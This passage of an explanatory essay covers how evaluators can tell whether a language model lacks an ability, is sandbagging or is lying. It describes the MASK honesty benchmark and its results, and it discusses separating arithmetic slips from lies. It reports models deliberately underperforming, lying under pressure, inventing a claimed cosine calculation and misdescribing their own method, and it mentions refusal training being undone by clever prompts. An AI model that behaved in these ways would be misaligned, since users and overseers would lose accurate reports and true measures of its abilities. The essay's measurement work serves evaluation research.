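Further training differs from other forms of elicitation because it changes the model. Harding and Sharadin hold that, strictly speaking, the result is a different model, so its success doesn't count as the original's. But if the further training took very little computing compared with the original training, they count the success as indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. They suggest that the amount of computing needed might measure how hard an ability is to bring out.

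The amount of training matters because a few examples may not cover every case. Addition has 200 column rules, one for each pair of digits with or without a carry. Ten sums of 20-digit numbers contain 200 columns, but with random digits some cases repeat, and on average only about 63% appear. If a model trained on those ten sums then added new 20-digit numbers almost perfectly, it must have learned the other 37% some other way. It could have worked them out from the regularities of addition, but earlier training is the more likely source. Training an untrained network on the same ten sums would be a good control, since if it learned nothing useful, the sums alone were not enough to teach addition.

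The content of the training also helps show whether it brought out an existing ability or taught a new one. Tsui's training in self-correction included little mathematics, so it probably brought out what Llama 3.1 8B could already do. Shintani's retraining covered every padded sum and may partly have taught addition afresh. Bai and colleagues' successful network is the clearest case of a new ability, because it started with random parameters and trained on worked multiplications.

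Training can also hide an ability. For example, developers train models on human ratings of their answers to make them refuse harmful requests, but a little more training or a clever prompt can often undo this. Harding and Sharadin conclude that such training mostly changes whether a model tries, not whether it would succeed. They admit that their account is awkward if no prompt could ever get the model to try. We would then want to say that it had lost the ability, even though it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried.

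Models have sometimes answered arithmetic questions wrongly on purpose. These errors don't show how well the model can add, so a low score is evidence of inability only if there is reason to think the model was trying. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that monitoring of the model's use within the company found no *sandbagging* (deliberate underperformance). This is some reassurance about that model, although monitoring can miss sandbagging.

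### What makes a wrong answer a lie

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) adopts a common philosophical definition of lying. A model lies when its statement differs from its belief and it intends its audience to believe the statement. It is inaccurate when its belief is false.

The sum of 4718263 and 2541605 is 7259868. If a model believes this but writes 7269868 to mislead someone, it is lying. If it believes the total is 7269868 and writes that, it is honest but wrong. If it has that false belief but writes 7259868 to deceive someone, it is lying even though its answer is correct. If it has no belief about the total, neither answer is a lie about it. The model gives the same wrong answer in the first two cases, so the wrong answer alone is not evidence of lying.

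Ren and colleagues argue that many tests of honesty really measure accuracy, so a model looks more honest whenever it learns more facts. Their benchmark, *MASK*, tries to separate the two. It has 1,500 scenarios in which another aim, such as writing a press statement or promoting a cause, conflicts with telling the truth. Each scenario concerns one checkable proposition, for example that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.

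The evaluators ask the model about the proposition neutrally and then, in a separate conversation, apply the pressure. In the neutral part, according to Scale Labs' *MASK* page, the model answers a direct question, such as whether living woolly mammoths can be found in the San Diego Zoo, three separate times. If its answers vary, the evaluators conclude that it has no stable belief. If they agree, it gets two related questions, and its answers to those must be consistent with the earlier ones. Another language model then extracts the claim from each response, and a program compares the belief with the statement made under pressure. In 27% of the scenarios in the private test set, the prompt contains the relevant facts, so the evaluators skip the questions about belief.

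Ren and colleagues tested 30 widely used models in early 2025. Four of their results show why the score needs care:

| Model | Lied | Explicitly honest | Evasive, or no clear belief | Accurate beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 21.8% | 33.7% | 78.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 73.0% | 23.0% |

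The main honesty score is the share of cases in which the model did not lie. The tiny Llama model scored 86.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 73.4%, although Claude was explicitly honest more than three times as often. A model with few stable beliefs can score well because it has few chances to contradict them. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute had more accurate beliefs but lower honesty scores. Ren and colleagues therefore also scored the models only on questions where they had a belief, and the link between compute and lying weakened but did not disappear.

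When GPT-4o was asked afterwards, without the pressure, whether it had lied, its replies agreed with the benchmark in 83.6% of the clear cases. This supports the results, but, as with GPT-4's false factors, recognising a falsehood later doesn't prove that the model recognised it at the time.

Later models score higher. On Scale Labs' private set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 72.3% without thinking and 82.1% with it, and Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking scores 95.3%. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and about 45% for Code World Model. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of Anthropic's figures, Claude Mythos Preview scores 95.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 90.3%.

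xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports dishonesty in just 1.9% of cases. It is tempting to compare this with Grok 2's 63%, but xAI used a modified version of the test that does not count obvious role-play as lying. The change is reasonable, because an actor who says false things on stage deceives nobody, and the original benchmark builds the intent to mislead into its scenarios without checking for it separately. But it means the two figures can't show how much more honest the Grok models have become.

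### When each question starts a new calculation

MASK measures a model's belief in one conversation and compares it with a statement the model makes in another. This works fairly well for stored facts, since a model that recalls a capital city once will usually recall it again. But a model has to redo a long sum each time it is asked, and it may make a mistake whether or not it is under pressure to lie.

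Suppose a model gets 80% of a set of sums right, and each attempt is independent. Without lying, it will be right when first asked and wrong under pressure in 16% of cases (0.8 × 0.2). MASK counts any difference between belief and statement as a lie, so it would also include cases where the first answer was wrong and the second was different. If the model never makes the same mistake twice, the two answers will differ in 36% of cases.

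Asking the neutral question three times helps less than one might expect:

| Procedure | False "lies", out of all sums | False "lies", out of sums with a stable neutral answer |
|---|---|---|
| One neutral answer, one under pressure | 36% | Not tested for stability |
| Three matching neutral answers, one under pressure | 10% | 20% |
| Three matching neutral answers, ten under pressure, any difference counted | 46% | 89% |

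The stability check's three questions remove about half of the sums, but the model still gets the remaining sums wrong 20% of the time when it calculates again. The check works better if the sums differ in difficulty. Suppose the model always gets half of them right and gets the other half right 60% of the time, so its overall accuracy is still 80%. Most of the unreliable sums then fail the check, and errors mistaken for lies fall to about 7% of the remaining sums.

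The last row of the table corresponds to a stricter version of MASK, in which Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted the model as lying if it lied in any run. Inspect Evals' *MASK*, a ready-made program for running the benchmark, offers a similar option. This is a sensible way to catch occasional lies about stable facts, but if it were applied to sums that the model sometimes gets wrong, most of the lies it counted would be slips.

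To separate the effect of pressure from ordinary inconsistency, an evaluator can measure how often the model contradicts itself without pressure. After the model gives three matching answers, the evaluator asks neutrally once more and treats this answer the same way as the one given under pressure. If, across 400 sums, the extra neutral answer differs from the first three 20% of the time and the answer under pressure differs 50% of the time, pressure accounts for about 30 of those 50 percentage points, give or take six.

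A model that always picks its most probable token will repeat its answer to an identical question, so the baseline prompts have to vary in wording. They should also match the pressure prompts in length, format and setting, but give the model no reason to prefer a false total. A pressure prompt is often longer than a neutral one and may ask for a polished paragraph with no room for working, which could cause more slips by itself.

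The direction of the errors is also informative. If a prompt gives the model a reason to report a low total in half of the cases and a high total in the other half, and its errors follow the incentive, ordinary slips are a poor explanation. Evaluators could also add an instruction to be honest, which Ren and colleagues found made Llama 2 7B lie less often. Such an instruction does little to help a model carry digits, so if it removes the errors made under pressure but not those made on neutral prompts, the pressure was probably causing the extra errors.

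Even this doesn't establish a lie. The model may never have had the right number and may have worked backwards from the one the user wanted, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with a suggested answer to the cosine problem. The same doubt applies to a model that offers a proof of a statement it calls false when asked neutrally. Evaluators need evidence about the run in which the model gave the wrong answer. If its written working repeatedly reaches the correct total and its final answer changes that total in the direction of the incentive, lying becomes a good explanation, though a single such case could be a copying error.

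An evaluator can more easily avoid the problem by using sums that the model gets right 99% of the time, because slips then produce a right answer followed by a wrong one in only about 1% of cases. Or the evaluator can put the correct total in the prompt, as some MASK scenarios do with other facts, so that the model only has to report it.

### Confident answers without a contrary belief

Some false statements seem dishonest even though the speaker has no contrary belief. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a value for the cosine of a large number as if it had calculated it, but researchers found no sign of a calculation. The model made a claim about the cosine and implied another about how it got the value. If it had no idea what the cosine was, the value it gave was not a lie. The implied claim that it had calculated the value would be a lie only if the model had some information that it hadn't.

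When a language model added two numbers one way and then described the schoolbook method, it seems to have reported how people do sums rather than consulted a record of its own calculation. It may well have had no such record. A false report of this kind is unreliable, but it need not contradict anything the model believes.

In his essay *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguishes bullshit from lying. A liar has to pay attention to the truth in order to steer people away from it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true, only whether it serves a purpose such as making a good impression. The made-up cosine is closer to bullshit than to lying, especially when the model built its figures around the user's suggestion.

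Calling an answer bullshit implies indifference to the truth, which is an attitude, but an answer can also fail to depend on the truth because the model is incapable of finding it. Bai and colleagues' failed network wrote wrong middle digits because it had no way of finding the right ones, and it could output only digits. It would be silly to call that bullshit. The word makes more sense for a model that had some information that it couldn't work out the answer and could have written that instead.

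A model is overconfident when its stated certainty exceeds its accuracy, but it may still be honest. Suppose it expresses certainty about its answers to 100 sums and gets 80 right. If it could not distinguish the 20 wrong answers from the others, its fault was poor judgement of its own reliability.

The case for dishonesty is stronger if the model did have such information. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Under MASK's definition of lying, the answer itself might not be a lie, because the model was unsure of it rather than believing it false. But the confidence it expressed would conflict with its uncertainty, and would be a lie if the model also intended to mislead. To establish this, evaluators would need to show that the uncertainty was available to the model when it wrote the answer and could have changed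 the wording.

It therefore seems best to call a false report of a calculation unfounded until there is evidence that the model believed otherwise. Developers can still train models not to make such reports, since someone who relies on the made-up cosine is misled whatever the model believed. A model that writes "this is a guess" avoids the problem under all three descriptions.

### From observations to conclusions

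The table assumes that the reference answers and the marking are correct.

| Observation | Conclusion it permits | Check still needed |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong answer without written working | The model failed this question in this setting | More questions of the same kind, and repeats |
| Nearly all answers wrong in one format | It fails in that format | Written working, other formats and solved examples |
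| Right with working, wrong without | It has a method that works when it can write out the steps | Whether it used a calculator |
| Failure under varied elicitation and after some training | "Cannot" is reasonable for the methods tried | Whether it was trying, and whether its errors fit a missing rule |
| Success after a little training on other material | It probably had the ability already | The same training on a model known to lack the ability |
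| Success after extensive training on the task | The trained model has the ability | Much less training, to learn about the original model |
| A probe reads the right answer during a wrong one | Information about the answer is present | Whether the model uses it |
| Right when asked neutrally, wrong once under pressure | The two answers differ | The baseline from further neutral questions |
| Errors under pressure exceed the baseline and follow the incentive | Pressure changes the model's answers | Whether it had the right answer in the same run |
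| Working repeatedly reaches the right total, and the final answer shifts it to suit the incentive | Lying is a good explanation | Whether it was openly playing a role |
| A claimed calculation that left no trace inside the model | The report is probably false | Whether the tracing could have missed it, and whether the model had information that it had not calculated |
| Stated certainty with frequent errors | The model is overconfident | Whether it had information that it was unsure |
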